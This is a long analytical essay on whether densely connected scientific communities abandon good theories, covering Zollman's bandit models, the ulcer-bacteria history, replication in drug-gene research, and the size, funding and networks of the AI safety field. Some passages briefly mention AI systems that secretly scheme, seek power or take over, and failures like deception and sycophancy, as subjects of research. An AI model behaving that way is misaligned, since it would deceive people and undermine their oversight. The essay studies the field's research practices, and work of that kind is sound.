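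The main search has limits too. It covers only papers in English, and 132 of the 184 came from the United States. PubMed had indexed 80 of the original 186 search results automatically, so some papers on the bacterial theory may lack the right label. Radomski and colleagues wanted to count how many researchers cited Palmer, but citation records for 1950 to 1970 are too sparse. They suggest that old funding applications might show whether anyone was still trying to work on bacteria.

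Even so, their evidence makes it unlikely that Palmer's paper caused researchers to drop the theory. They think the paper at most reassured researchers that they had not missed much by abandoning the theory.

### Other reasons to look away from bacteria

Some early research on bacteria as a cause of ulcers failed because researchers blamed the wrong bacteria. In 1907 and 1908, Turck reported a link between ulcers and *Bacillus coli*, but others couldn't reproduce it. Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci that spread through the blood from infected teeth, tonsils or sinuses, and recommended removing the source surgically. Other researchers failed to replicate his results, and critics pointed out that nobody could remove every possible source of infection. By 1940 his theory had lost its support.

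Meanwhile, treatments aimed at acid were working. In 1943 Dragstedt and Owens introduced vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve controlling acid secretion. It remained the most effective treatment until the late 1970s. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. Others thought several causes acted together. In 1950 Sullivan and McKell proposed that ulcers develop when the combined causes outweigh a person's resistance, but they did not list bacteria among those causes.

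So, unlike the agents in Zollman's simulations, these researchers were not choosing between two theories, but parts of the history still resemble a bandit problem. Early results for the bacterial theory were disappointing because people tested poor versions of it, and acid treatments then worked well enough that few had a reason to go back to it. That could happen in a densely or a sparsely connected field. To blame the network, one would need to show that hearing about the early failures discouraged people who would otherwise have carried on. A search that begins in 1943 can't settle this, because the theory had apparently lost most of its support by then.

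Šešelja and Straßer think the bacterial theory was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, even after Palmer's study, because its supporters had ways to answer the objections and plenty of research left to do. If they are right, ulcer researchers neglected a promising theory, but that alone does not show that they abandoned it because a misleading result spread too widely.

### How hard it is to find a true example

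Radomski and colleagues set out two criteria for a historical example of the harm that Zollman describes:

- The community must at first pursue a hypothesis that is better than its rivals and then abandon it.
- The main reason must be that misleading results spread widely, and not something else, such as dogmatism or bias.

They think few cases meet even the first criterion, because a community that might reject a good theory usually splits over it, and the controversy keeps the theory under discussion. The best-known cases of neglected theories are Mendel's genetics, continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers. Of these, only the ulcer case had seemed to meet the second criterion, and they argue that it doesn't.

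The shortage of clear historical cases is a serious problem for anyone citing history as evidence that too much communication has harmed science, but it is weaker evidence that such harm is rare. Historians can recognise a premature consensus only if somebody later revives the abandoned theory and shows that it was better. If nobody returns to it, the field's history will look like an ordinary success. The simulations also predict the most trouble when two theories are almost equally good, and in those cases hardly anyone would notice the mistake.

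Radomski and colleagues also doubt that the standard story was ever plausible. The more people read a flawed study, the more likely it is that one of them will notice the flaw. If each reader independently had a 1% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 10% with ten readers and 95% with 300. The agents in Zollman's simulations can't spot flaws, because they see only a number of successes and can't ask how a colleague obtained it.

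Freedberg and Barron had already found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients in 1940 and explained why it was important to use silver stain. Palmer cited their paper but still used another stain. Šešelja and Straßer draw the opposite lesson from Zollman's, that information flowed too poorly among ulcer researchers, though they say this needs further study. Palmer's example suggests a complication, because better communication would have helped only if somebody had cared enough about the bacterial theory to act on Freedberg and Barron's warning about the stain. When a community has lost interest in a theory, few of its members may bother to check a study that refutes it.

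Radomski and colleagues largely accept that a model can show that a process is possible without a historical case. The process might operate only in special conditions, or other causes might usually hide it. But they think that without one, nobody can cite past damage as evidence that dense communication is dangerous. How much it threatens real science remains an open question.

There seems to be no published reply to their reassessment. Some modellers still use historical cases as simplified examples. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) returns to phlogiston and oxygen. Its simulated researchers hold separate beliefs about what each theory predicts and which theory is right. In one simulation, eight researchers measure how much gas a burning substance absorbs, and another eight measure how its mass changes. If the researchers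 share only their beliefs about what each theory predicts, the gas group comes to favour phlogiston and the mass group oxygen. If they also share how strongly they favour each theory, both groups choose oxygen. The extra communication helps here, but Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge that the real debates were more varied than their two theories, so the simulation is not evidence about what happened to the chemists.

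### Thousands of claims about drugs and genes

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) examined 51,292 claims that a certain drug increases or decreases the activity of a certain gene. The researchers checked the claims, which came from 3,363 papers, against results from a separate programme in which robots had tested thousands of drugs on human cells and measured how the genes responded. They counted a claim as replicated if the robots' results went in the same direction.

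Of the claims, 55.6% replicated, whereas a random match would agree in direction about half the time. The robots' results for many genes varied with the type of cell, the dose or the duration. Among claims for which the results were consistent across these conditions, 60.4% replicated. Claims with very strong support in the literature, averaging about seven papers each, had a still higher replication rate. They replicated 45.5% more often than expected by chance, compared with 19% for claims with little support, most of which rested on a single paper.

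Danchev and colleagues analysed research communities using 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and consistent results from the robots. They treated everyone who had published on a claim as a community and measured how centralised it was by calculating the Gini coefficient of the number of papers each author had written about the claim. The coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is zero when everyone has written the same number of papers and rises when a few people have written most of them.

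Danchev and colleagues also measured how independent the papers were. The overlap between two papers is the number of authors they share divided by the total number of different authors. If two papers have four authors each and share two of them, their overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. The independence score is 1 minus the average overlap between all pairs of papers. They calculated similar scores for the methods the papers used and the earlier papers they cited.

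| Feature of the research on a claim | Odds ratio for replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the literature | 23.20 | 9.08–59.3 |
| Independence of authors | 6.31 | 4.07–9.79 |
| Independence of methods | 6.30 | 3.44–11.53 |
| Independence of earlier papers cited | 5.53 | 2.58–11.84 |
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 0.27–0.48 |

Each odds ratio compares the highest value in the sample with the lowest. For example, if 75% of claims from the least centralised communities replicated, an odds ratio of 0.36 would mean that about 52% of claims from the most centralised ones did, which is hardly better than chance.

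These figures come from considering each feature separately. When Danchev and colleagues put all the features into one model, centralisation and support in the literature largely accounted for the effects of the others. This is unsurprising because centralised communities also tended to use the same methods and cite the same papers. That overlap makes it hard to say which feature matters most.

Widely supported claims were about 45% more likely to replicate if a decentralised community had studied them than if a centralised one had. If all the support came from a centralised community, a widely supported claim had a similar predicted chance of replicating to a claim supported by only one paper.

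### Repeated mistakes and abandoned theories

Danchev and colleagues found that results from centralised communities replicated less well. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (Wu, Li and Evans, 2018), which shares an author with that study, attributes this to a lack of independence between experiments. The same people used the same techniques, had read the same literature, and brought the same expectations to their data. Pairs of papers with an author in common agreed about the direction of an effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for pairs without one. The replication finding also seems to support simulations that Danchev and colleagues cite, in which misleading early results spread more easily through dense networks, but that spread is probably not its cause.

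A standard formula in statistics shows how much this can matter. If *n* studies are equally precise and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent studies. Seven studies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 1.75 independent ones. This would help explain why many papers from a centralised community could be little better than one.

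In the bandit model, by contrast, every test is independent, and the danger is that testing stops. These biologists kept testing claims and kept getting the same unreliable answer. To make their experiments more independent, different teams would have had to use different methods, and having fewer readers for each paper would not have achieved this.

Danchev and colleagues' data could hardly reveal the failure that Zollman describes. If an early experiment on a true claim goes badly and everyone loses interest, the claim will have one paper or none, and the analysis of communities excludes claims that don't have several supporting papers. Their measure of centralisation also doesn't measure network density. If one team of four wrote every paper on a claim, all its members would have written the same number, so centralisation would be zero even though the papers were not independent. Since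 all the papers were published, researchers outside a team could read its results without working with it.

The correlation also does not establish the direction of causation. If an effect is real and easy to detect, many separate teams may find it and publish, which makes the community decentralised. If the effect is false, other teams may look for it, find nothing and not publish, so that most of the published papers come from the team that first reported it. The community would then be centralised because the claim was unreliable. Danchev and colleagues did find that communities were more centralised when the first confirmation of a claim shared authors with the original report. They suggest that close-knit groups may discourage outsiders from working on a claim or publishing what they find, but they call this result exploratory.

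Their models allow for differences in journal prominence and in how much the robots' results varied, but specialised communities may also study effects that are harder to measure. The 2,493 claims are also not all independent evidence, because they rest on only 1,282 papers and many share a team and methods. In a 2018 preprint, *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results*, Danchev and colleagues wrote that such communities "tend to publish fragile findings". In the published version, they wrote more cautiously that these communities are "associated with" less replicable findings.

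They nonetheless recommend policies that encourage decentralised collaboration. They acknowledge that this has drawbacks, because repeat collaborators produce more, and projects like the sequencing of the human genome need large, coordinated teams. Having separate teams check important claims with different methods seems a sensible precaution whatever the direction of causation, and it doesn't require anyone to share less.

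### Crowding around popular topics

Other publication records provide more direct evidence about diversity. Wu and colleagues studied twenty-first-century physics and found that when universities collaborated more densely, their physicists investigated a narrower range of topics. They conclude that collaboration narrowed the topics more than shared topics led to collaboration. This fits the idea that connections reduce diversity, but a narrower range of topics is not necessarily a mistake. They also describe a contest in which 733 programmers worked on a genetics problem. Those who could see one another's intermediate solutions tried fewer approaches but did better, perhaps because the problem was fairly simple.

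In earlier research on millions of biomedical papers and patents, Evans and others found that as a field grew larger and denser, scientists increasingly clustered around popular drugs and biological mechanisms. This worked well in young fields, where there was still much to discover about the popular topics. In mature fields, researchers clustered partly because nobody had published the failures, so they kept returning to ideas that others had already tested and found false.

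## How AI safety research is connected

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Their field is small and young, and people have only recently begun to measure who works with whom.

### How many people work in the field

A September 2025 count put the field at about 1,100 full-time jobs, 620 of them in technical research and 489 in governance, policy and advocacy. The same author had estimated 400 for 2022. The count covers organisations that visibly work on AI safety. Its author found them through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

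The count is too high in some places and too low in others. It lists one organisation twice, once with ten jobs and once with 40. It also lists 25 jobs at a Cambridge centre, though someone who works there thinks only about a quarter of the centre's research is relevant. But it leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as researchers who work on safety without using the label, and it lists ten technical jobs at a Berkeley centre where a member puts the number at 18.

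Safety staff at AI companies are the hardest to count. The 2025 list has 40 technical jobs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a much higher estimate, made at her request by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of those three companies and xAI. Anthropic had 119 of the 373. Glass.ai included people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who report bugs for a reward, but the three larger companies still said its figures were too low, without giving their own. Using the 373 in place of the 2025 list's figures for these companies would bring the whole field to nearly 1,400.

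There seems to be no good count for 2026, and the field may have grown a lot since the 2025 count. According to an overview of hiring from this spring, 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to finish AI safety fellowships this year, about twice the number of jobs counted in 2025. Not all of them will stay in the field.

### Who writes papers with whom

Doctoral students in the social sciences have mapped co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students have released a first version and asked for corrections, so the figures may change.

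The students wanted to collect the papers that people in the field regard as its canon. They began with landmark papers, searched social media, forums and the work of prominent researchers for more, and checked the result against four expert reading lists. This method probably makes the field look more connected than it is, because searching for a prominent researcher's other papers turns up papers that share an author with one already in the collection. One AI safety researcher told the students that adding the papers listed by training programmes and non-profits would bring the total to 400 or 500.

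In the students' network, two people have a link if they wrote a paper together. For a paper with *n* authors, the link has a weight of

1/√(*n* − 1),

so it counts for 1 if the paper has two authors, 0.5 if it has five and 0.1 if it has 101. This keeps papers with very long author lists from swamping the rest, although they still count for more in total. An author of the 101-person paper gets a hundred links, which add up to 10.

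More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected component, meaning that a chain of co-authors joins any two of them. A connected network can have very few links, so this does not necessarily indicate a densely connected community, although the students think it suggests one. If all 1,815 authors stood in a line and each had written only with the people next to them, they would form one component with a density of about 0.001.

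The students don't give the number of links, so the exact density is unknown, but it is probably low. If every paper had 20 authors and no two people wrote together twice, there would be 38,000 links among about 1.65 million possible pairs of authors, a density of 0.023. To match the 0.22 of a ten-person cycle, each paper would need about 61 authors. People could still have many contacts at a low density, since the average researcher in the 20-author example would have 42 co-authors.

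The links also depend heavily on a few people. The students measured betweenness centrality, which is high for someone who lies on many of the shortest paths between other people. Fewer than 10% of authors have more than one affiliation across the papers, but they make up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for centrality. That group must be well under a quarter of all authors, probably because most authors have a centrality of zero. Most of the authors with more than one affiliation moved between universities and companies in mid-career.

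Some of this pattern follows from how the measure works. An author with only one paper in the collection can't be on a shortest path between two others, because her co-authors are all directly linked to one another. A central author therefore has at least two papers, which also gives her more chances to list a second affiliation. To show that changing employers makes people central, the students would have to compare people who changed employers with people who wrote as many papers but stayed.

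The network of institutions looks similar, with 95.6% of them in one component. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more papers than any other institution, but elite universities rank higher on how well connected their partners are. The students conclude that the companies are fairly insular. But some fellowship programmes use mentors from universities, and a fellow may list her university on a paper she wrote during the programme, so universities may look more central than they are.

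Institutions were only slightly more likely to collaborate with others of their own type than chance would predict (0.087 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference). The students compare AI safety to a trading zone, in which companies, universities and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power but keep their independence.

### The gap between safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers also study harm from AI, but they mostly work on present harms, such as biased decisions, while AI safety researchers pay more attention to controlling very capable systems and preventing catastrophes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, measures how often the two groups write papers together.

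The study began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. An author counts as purely safety if all the keywords in her papers come from the safety list, and as mixed if her papers contain keywords from both lists.

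By this definition the field is much larger, with 9,634 purely safety authors, more than fifteen times the number of technical jobs in the 2025 count. But 87% of them have only one paper in the collection, so most probably worked on the subject only briefly. The 1,233 with at least two papers are a better guide to the size of the core.

Roytburg and Miller included only authors with at least two papers in their network. In it, 83.1% of links joined people on the same side, compared with about half if purely safety and purely ethics authors had chosen each other at random. Among links involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author. For ethics authors the figure was 68.2%.

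However, 51% of the people in this network are mixed. The three percentages fit together exactly if every author belongs to one of two groups, so Roytburg and Miller presumably either left the mixed authors out or assigned each to the nearer side. If they left them out, the 83.1% excludes the half of the network most likely to connect the two sides. But a single keyword from the other field's list is enough to classify someone as mixed, so many of these people may have little involvement with that field.

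Other figures also point to a real but moderate separation. A chain of at most five links connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% Roytburg and Miller would expect if the labels were unrelated to who worked together.

Roytburg and Miller claim that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields, but their detailed results give a similar figure for authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, the figure was still 86.4%. The connections do run through a few very collaborative people, but this is almost as true when the network is divided at random.

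Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and company reports, where a lot of AI safety research appears. They also point out that co-authorship doesn't show who reads or influences whom. Researchers in the two fields could know each other's results well and still rarely write papers together.

### Forums, fellowships and funders

Co-authorship also misses many connections within AI safety. Ahmed and colleagues studied the field's culture around the time the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. They call the field an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other.

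The study illustrates this with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where discussions about the future of AI persuade her to work on AI risk. She takes a job at a technology company, and in her spare time she reads safety research posted on the same forums. One community has influenced her choice of career, her view of the problem and what she reads about it. The study explains well how such a community holds together, but it wasn't designed to compare AI safety with other fields, so it can't show that the field is unusually close-knit.

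The journalist Celia Ford described more of these connections in her December 2025 Transformer article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Researchers and funders cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, often in the same few buildings, and many are friends, housemates or partners. Staff also move between organisations. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of advanced AI models, grew out of another safety non-profit and has hired people from AI companies and a major funder.

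That funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article discloses. The hiring overview from this spring includes a guess that well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, and an estimate from one of the funder's former employees that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as grantmakers in the field. Two research groups that have never met may therefore have had to convince the same person that their plans were worth funding.

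Fellowships also connect researchers. They bring in many newcomers, but few experienced people are available to supervise them, so a small number of mentors influence what many newcomers work on. Ford's article suggests how this can favour one topic, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how an AI model produces its answers by studying its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in this topic misguided and attributes the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, wrote that demand from students and funders had drawn language researchers into the topic. In the week of Ford's article, however, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of this work.

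Much of the field's discussion takes place on LessWrong, an online forum, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Researchers have to earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, even if they work in AI alignment. People can respond to new work on these forums within days, while even a fast conference takes about three months. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that when he asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at academic conferences, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

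AI companies also keep some information private. A former OpenAI employee told Ford that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. This is only one anonymous account, but it illustrates how people can have close personal ties to a company's researchers and still not see all of their results.

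Several readers of Transformer thought Ford's picture was out of date. One pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants in an effort to involve more academics, and could afford only half the projects it wanted to support. The same reader said that most participants in MATS, a leading fellowship programme, publish at mainstream conferences. Another said that the field no longer recruits mainly among effective altruists and rationalists, as it did in its early years. This reader also doubted that academia would look less insular in a fair comparison, which nobody seems to have made.

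### Disagreement within the field

People who share forums and funders don't necessarily agree. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the field should do. Many held what he calls traditional views, for example that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. But he found more opposition to these views than he had expected, and thought the field was more divided on many important questions than an outsider might think. His interviews can show that experts disagree but not how common the disagreement is, and opinions may have shifted in the two years since.

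*Expert Survey* (2025), a more recent survey, asked experts to rate research areas in AI reliability and security. They disagreed more about ways of making AI systems safe than about ways of evaluating the risks. Three of the ten most disputed areas concerned the security of hardware and infrastructure. The experts also disagreed about several areas of basic theory, particularly about how likely research there was to make progress.

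The disagreement is different when a survey includes AI experts from outside AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one seeing AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they can't. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Much of AI safety builds on this idea. If these experts are typical, some of the field's central ideas are not well known outside it.

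What people work on matters more for the bandit models than what they say in interviews, and the 2025 count gives some idea of it. About 120 of the technical jobs it lists are at organisations classed under interpretability, 100 are at ones that mainly evaluate AI models, and nearly 90 are at ones that work on the safety of language models. Only eight are at active organisations in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and choose. These figures are crude because the list puts each organisation in a single category. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's jobs count as interpretability, and about a third of all the technical jobs are in a miscellaneous group that includes Google DeepMind.

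## Whether the models show that AI safety is at special risk

Critics of AI safety research have worried for years that the field could settle on the wrong ideas. Celia Ford makes the fullest case in an article for Transformer. She argues that researchers and funders who share cities, offices and social lives may mistake groupthink for truth, and that their research gathers in "a few small clusters" when it should be more varied. She quotes a 2025 paper on scheming, the possibility that AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. The paper warns that a small, overlapping group of researchers from one tight-knit community wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming. It compares this with the ape language research of fifty years ago, in which confirmation bias and insularity led well-meaning scientists astray.

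People inside the field have made similar points on its forums. If newcomers must accept the arguments of a few standard texts before anyone takes them seriously, they are likely to make the same mistakes as everyone else.

One forum commenter applies the Zollman effect to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has supplied much of AI safety's funding. The commenter argues that people who try to keep up with the whole community's hot topics have less time and curiosity left for their own. This worry is plausible, but it differs from the mechanism in Zollman's simulations. Nobody seems to have published a network model fitted to AI safety, so any claim that the models show the field is in danger is an inference from much more general results.

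Ford, one of the critics, wants AI safety researchers to have more contact with outsiders, whereas Zollman's modelling result, taken alone, supports less contact among the researchers themselves.

### The argument from the bandit model

To apply the bandit model to AI safety, one needs five premises:

1. The field's problems are hard, and each result is weak evidence about which approach is best.
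2. The field is small.
3. Results and opinions reach nearly everyone in it.
4. Researchers work on whichever approach looks best at the time.
5. An approach produces evidence only while somebody is working on it.

If all five premises are true, a few unlucky results could lead everyone to drop the best approach, and there would be no new results to correct the mistake. For AI safety to be at special risk, the premises would also have to fit it better than they fit other fields, and nobody has made that comparison.

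### How weak the feedback is

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but expresses strong worry about future ones. If the danger lies mainly in systems that don't exist yet, good results on today's models are weak evidence that a method will work on those systems.

Suppose a training method passes a test on today's models 95% of the time if it will work on far more capable systems, and 90% of the time if it won't. Each pass multiplies the odds that the method will work by only 1.06, so an undecided researcher would need 55 passes in a row to become 95% confident. A single failure halves the odds, which cancels about thirteen passes, even though good methods fail one test in twenty. Under these conditions, bad luck could easily put people off a good method.

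The bandit model leaves out a worse possibility. If some failure appears only in more capable systems, tests on current ones will all miss it, just as more biopsies with Palmer's stain would have kept missing the bacteria that cause ulcers. Changing who reads whose results would not correct this kind of mistake.

Parts of the field get much better feedback. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", but points out that researchers now have benchmarks and auditing tools for common failures, such as deception and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten such failures, using training methods that ran for about half an hour on one chip. When feedback comes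 this fast and good methods clearly beat bad ones, the Zollman effect should be small or absent.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are only proxies for how models behave in use, and that no benchmarks exist for failures that are new or were too rare to be worth measuring. The assumption that feedback is weak therefore fits research on future systems much better than research on failures that people can already measure.

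### Few people or few opinions

AI safety is a small field, but its roughly 1,100 to 1,400 people would be a very large group in the simulations. Complete networks of only 100 agents found the better theory more than 99% of the time. However, those agents start with independent random opinions, which may not be true of people who learned the subject from the same mentors and reading lists.

If each round brings only a little evidence, the risk in a complete network depends on the number of independent starting opinions, not the number of people:

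| Independent starting opinions | Approximate chance of abandoning the better theory |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 1,100 | 0.1% |

A field of 1,100 people with five independent starting opinions would be about as fragile as a group of five. Nobody has measured how many independent starting opinions AI safety has, and it would be hard to do, but that number matters more to the argument than the headcount does.

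Some evidence suggests that the number is not tiny. The experts McLean interviewed disagreed on many important questions. A reader who replied to Ford's article in Transformer pointed out that AI companies, government institutes, start-ups, non-profits and universities all do the research, and called the variety of research agendas "truly astounding". Not everyone entered the field through the standard texts. One researcher who began working on safety before reading them wrote that he had arrived with a better feel for numerical methods than the people already there, from whom he then learned a great deal.

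Researchers at different organisations may still hold the same opinions if they trained together or had to convince the same grantmakers. The companies and governments that pay for their own research provide some protection against this, because one funder's change of mind can't end an approach everywhere.

The field's size also doesn't show how many people are working on any one question. Agent foundations, for example, has only eight jobs in the 2025 count. At that size, a disagreement about which of two theories to pursue would involve about as many people as there were agents in Zollman's simulations. The larger field would help only if some of its members were willing to join in.

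### Who sees what

Size and density are separate properties in the models. A network can be small and sparse, like a dozen people who never read one another's work, or large and dense, like ten thousand who all read the same forum. A complete network becomes more reliable as it grows, so if AI safety is both small and dense, recruiting more people who think independently would help without requiring anyone to communicate less.

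In Zollman's model, two researchers are linked if they see each other's results, whether or not they write papers together. Much of the AI safety field reads the same forums, which carry opinions as well as results, so the network for public results is probably close to complete among the field's most active members.

Results that AI companies keep to themselves are an exception. As in Wu's model of industrial research, this secrecy could delay a premature consensus among outsiders. But outsiders would also lose a lot, because some results require access to models that only the companies have.

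It is also unclear who belongs to the network. *What holds AI safety together?* mapped the co-authors of 200 papers, but a reader commented that about 5,000 papers cite just one of those, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Many of the citing papers probably have little to do with safety, but some of their authors have encountered the field's ideas without joining its social circle. If AI safety researchers dropped a good approach, some of these people might not hear about the decision or might not care.

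AI safety can be seen as one close-knit group within the larger community of people who study AI, and its separation from the rest could be useful. In the simulations by Jonard and colleagues, large communities did best when they consisted of close-knit groups with a modest number of links between them. Roytburg and Miller instead treat the gap between AI safety and AI ethics as a problem to solve, and propose shared research programmes and venues. But the gap preserves rival answers only where both groups are asking the same question, and a researcher who studies biased hiring software is not testing a rival theory of how to control a superhuman system.

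### Whether dropped approaches go quiet

The premise that researchers back whatever looks best has some support. Another reader of Transformer, who runs an AI safety programme, agreed that the field overvalues fast progress within its existing paradigm, and recalled a surge in 2021 of teams wanting to work on mechanistic interpretability.

Zollman's agents are myopic in that they switch as soon as the evidence slightly favors the alternative. People who choose a fashionable topic don't necessarily behave this way. Students tend to stay with a topic once they have trained in it, and in Zollman's later simulations that kind of stubbornness kept theories from being abandoned. Some donors also look for work that others won't fund. AI safety may suffer less from people dropping approaches too readily than from newcomers never taking up the less popular ones.

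Whether a neglected approach stops producing evidence depends on the approach. *What just happened?*, an essay by an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how Paul Christiano, an influential figure in the field, argued that advanced AI might come from existing methods without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. According to the essay, events have vindicated him. The evidence arrived because companies kept scaling up their models, and it would have arrived whatever safety researchers thought. The bandit model doesn't apply to questions like this, and being well connected simply helps people learn about the evidence.

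The same essay describes an approach for which no such evidence will arrive unless someone tries to develop it. Its author thinks that a better theory of intelligence could help people align AI systems built with existing methods, and that Christiano's way of dividing up the subject implicitly ruled this out. Companies don't learn whether such a theory would help by scaling up their models. The author also argues that people took Christiano's successful predictions as support for OpenAI's research directions and overall strategy, which the predictions had not tested. If that is right, the field gave evidence about one question too much weight in judging another, and none of the models in this literature represents that mistake.

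A field may also overlook an approach that hardly anyone has written about. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* tries to catalogue the field's research agendas. The review says it aims to include early-stage work but mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind that can already fill a paper. A funder who relied on such a catalogue would see the approaches that already have followers and might conclude that there was nothing else to fund.

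### When no experiment returns a success rate

Much of the most influential work in AI safety consists of arguments about systems that nobody has built. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, says empirical feedback loops and formal methods are two of the most important aids to verifying research. A theorem about an idealised agent has a proof that readers can check, and an experiment on a current model has a result. But a claim that very capable systems will tend to seek power, for example, may not have a proof or an experimental result yet.

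There is no natural equivalent here of six successes in ten tests. A persuasive argument could be counted as a success, but how persuasive people find it depends partly on what their colleagues think of it. The models of shared opinions and arguments seem closer to this kind of work, and their results differ on whether more contact is dangerous. In the simulations by Borg and colleagues, where researchers exchange arguments and can recognise a good reply, better-connected researchers tended to do better. But when people share only their verdicts, they can start a cascade in which later agreement adds no information.

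Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the field has already settled on a mistaken assumption. He says the belief that all sufficiently capable AI systems will resemble animals "approaches dogma". He points out that animals evolved under pressure to survive and reproduce as individual actors, and AI systems did not. If he is right, the error spread because people found the arguments convincing or assumed somebody else had checked them, not because of unlucky experiments. The models can't show whether he is right, because the field's members would mostly agree whether the consensus was mistaken or correct.

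*What just happened?* provides evidence of a different problem. It claims that alignment researchers did not say what they thought about the AI companies because they were extremely afraid of publicly criticising powerful people. The author reread an old post on the subject, discovered a strong vote they had cast against it, and thinks they cast it because they were afraid the field would alienate OpenAI. This is one insider's account, written to persuade, but the admission is more credible than an accusation against other people because it goes against the author's own interest.

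That episode looks much more like conformity than like the Zollman effect. It also makes interviews in which experts disagree less reassuring. In the simulations by Weatherall and O'Connor, strong conformity led nearly every group to act alike even though its members often still believed different things. Judging whether the field is exploring enough would require knowing what its members work on and say in public, as well as what they tell an interviewer in private.

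### Could a small group choose better?

Some people in AI safety see the field's small size as an advantage. They argue that the ideas that spread in a large field are those that appeal to the median researcher. A small community of unusually able people can decide whom to admit and what standards to apply, so better ideas may spread instead. The leaders of a small enough organisation can also act on their own goals and values, while large institutions tend to follow whatever their funders and competitors reward.

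One reply is that ideas in a small community also spread by appealing to the median member of that community. If that person is more able than the median person in a large field, the advantage comes from ability, and a large community of equally able people would have it too. One person can decide who joins a group of three, but a group of a hundred needs collective rules, and it then starts to face the same incentives as a group of a thousand.

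Another objection from the models is that ability doesn't protect a group whose members think alike. Zollman's agents update their beliefs perfectly and still abandon the better theory. If nine experts are each right 70% of the time but always agree with one another, their majority is also right 70% of the time. The majority of nine less able people, who are each right 60% of the time but judge independently, is right 73% of the time. If the experts were independent too, their majority would be right 90% of the time. Selecting for ability is therefore worthwhile, but selecting people who already share the group's view of the problem may cancel the benefit.

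Still, researchers need some shared assumptions. Without them, they have to argue about the basics every time they meet and can't build on one another's work. People on the field's forums have compared its research groups to start-ups, which all need the same basic skills but should try different products. The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't settle which beliefs the groups should share and which they should vary.

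### The cost of waiting

Several researchers think the field has little time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* warns that alignment may need a lot of labour in a short time, and that human researchers are slow and few.

Zollman's first model suggests that a deadline can favor a more connected network. Suppose ten researchers are all testing the better of two theories, whose success rates differ by 0.001, and each runs 1,000 tests a month. After five years, an agent who started undecided will on average be 99% confident that the theory is better if the network is complete, but only 81% confident if it is a cycle. A confidence of 81% is enough if she only has to choose a theory, but not if she has to be nearly certain before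 anyone relies on it to make a powerful system safe.

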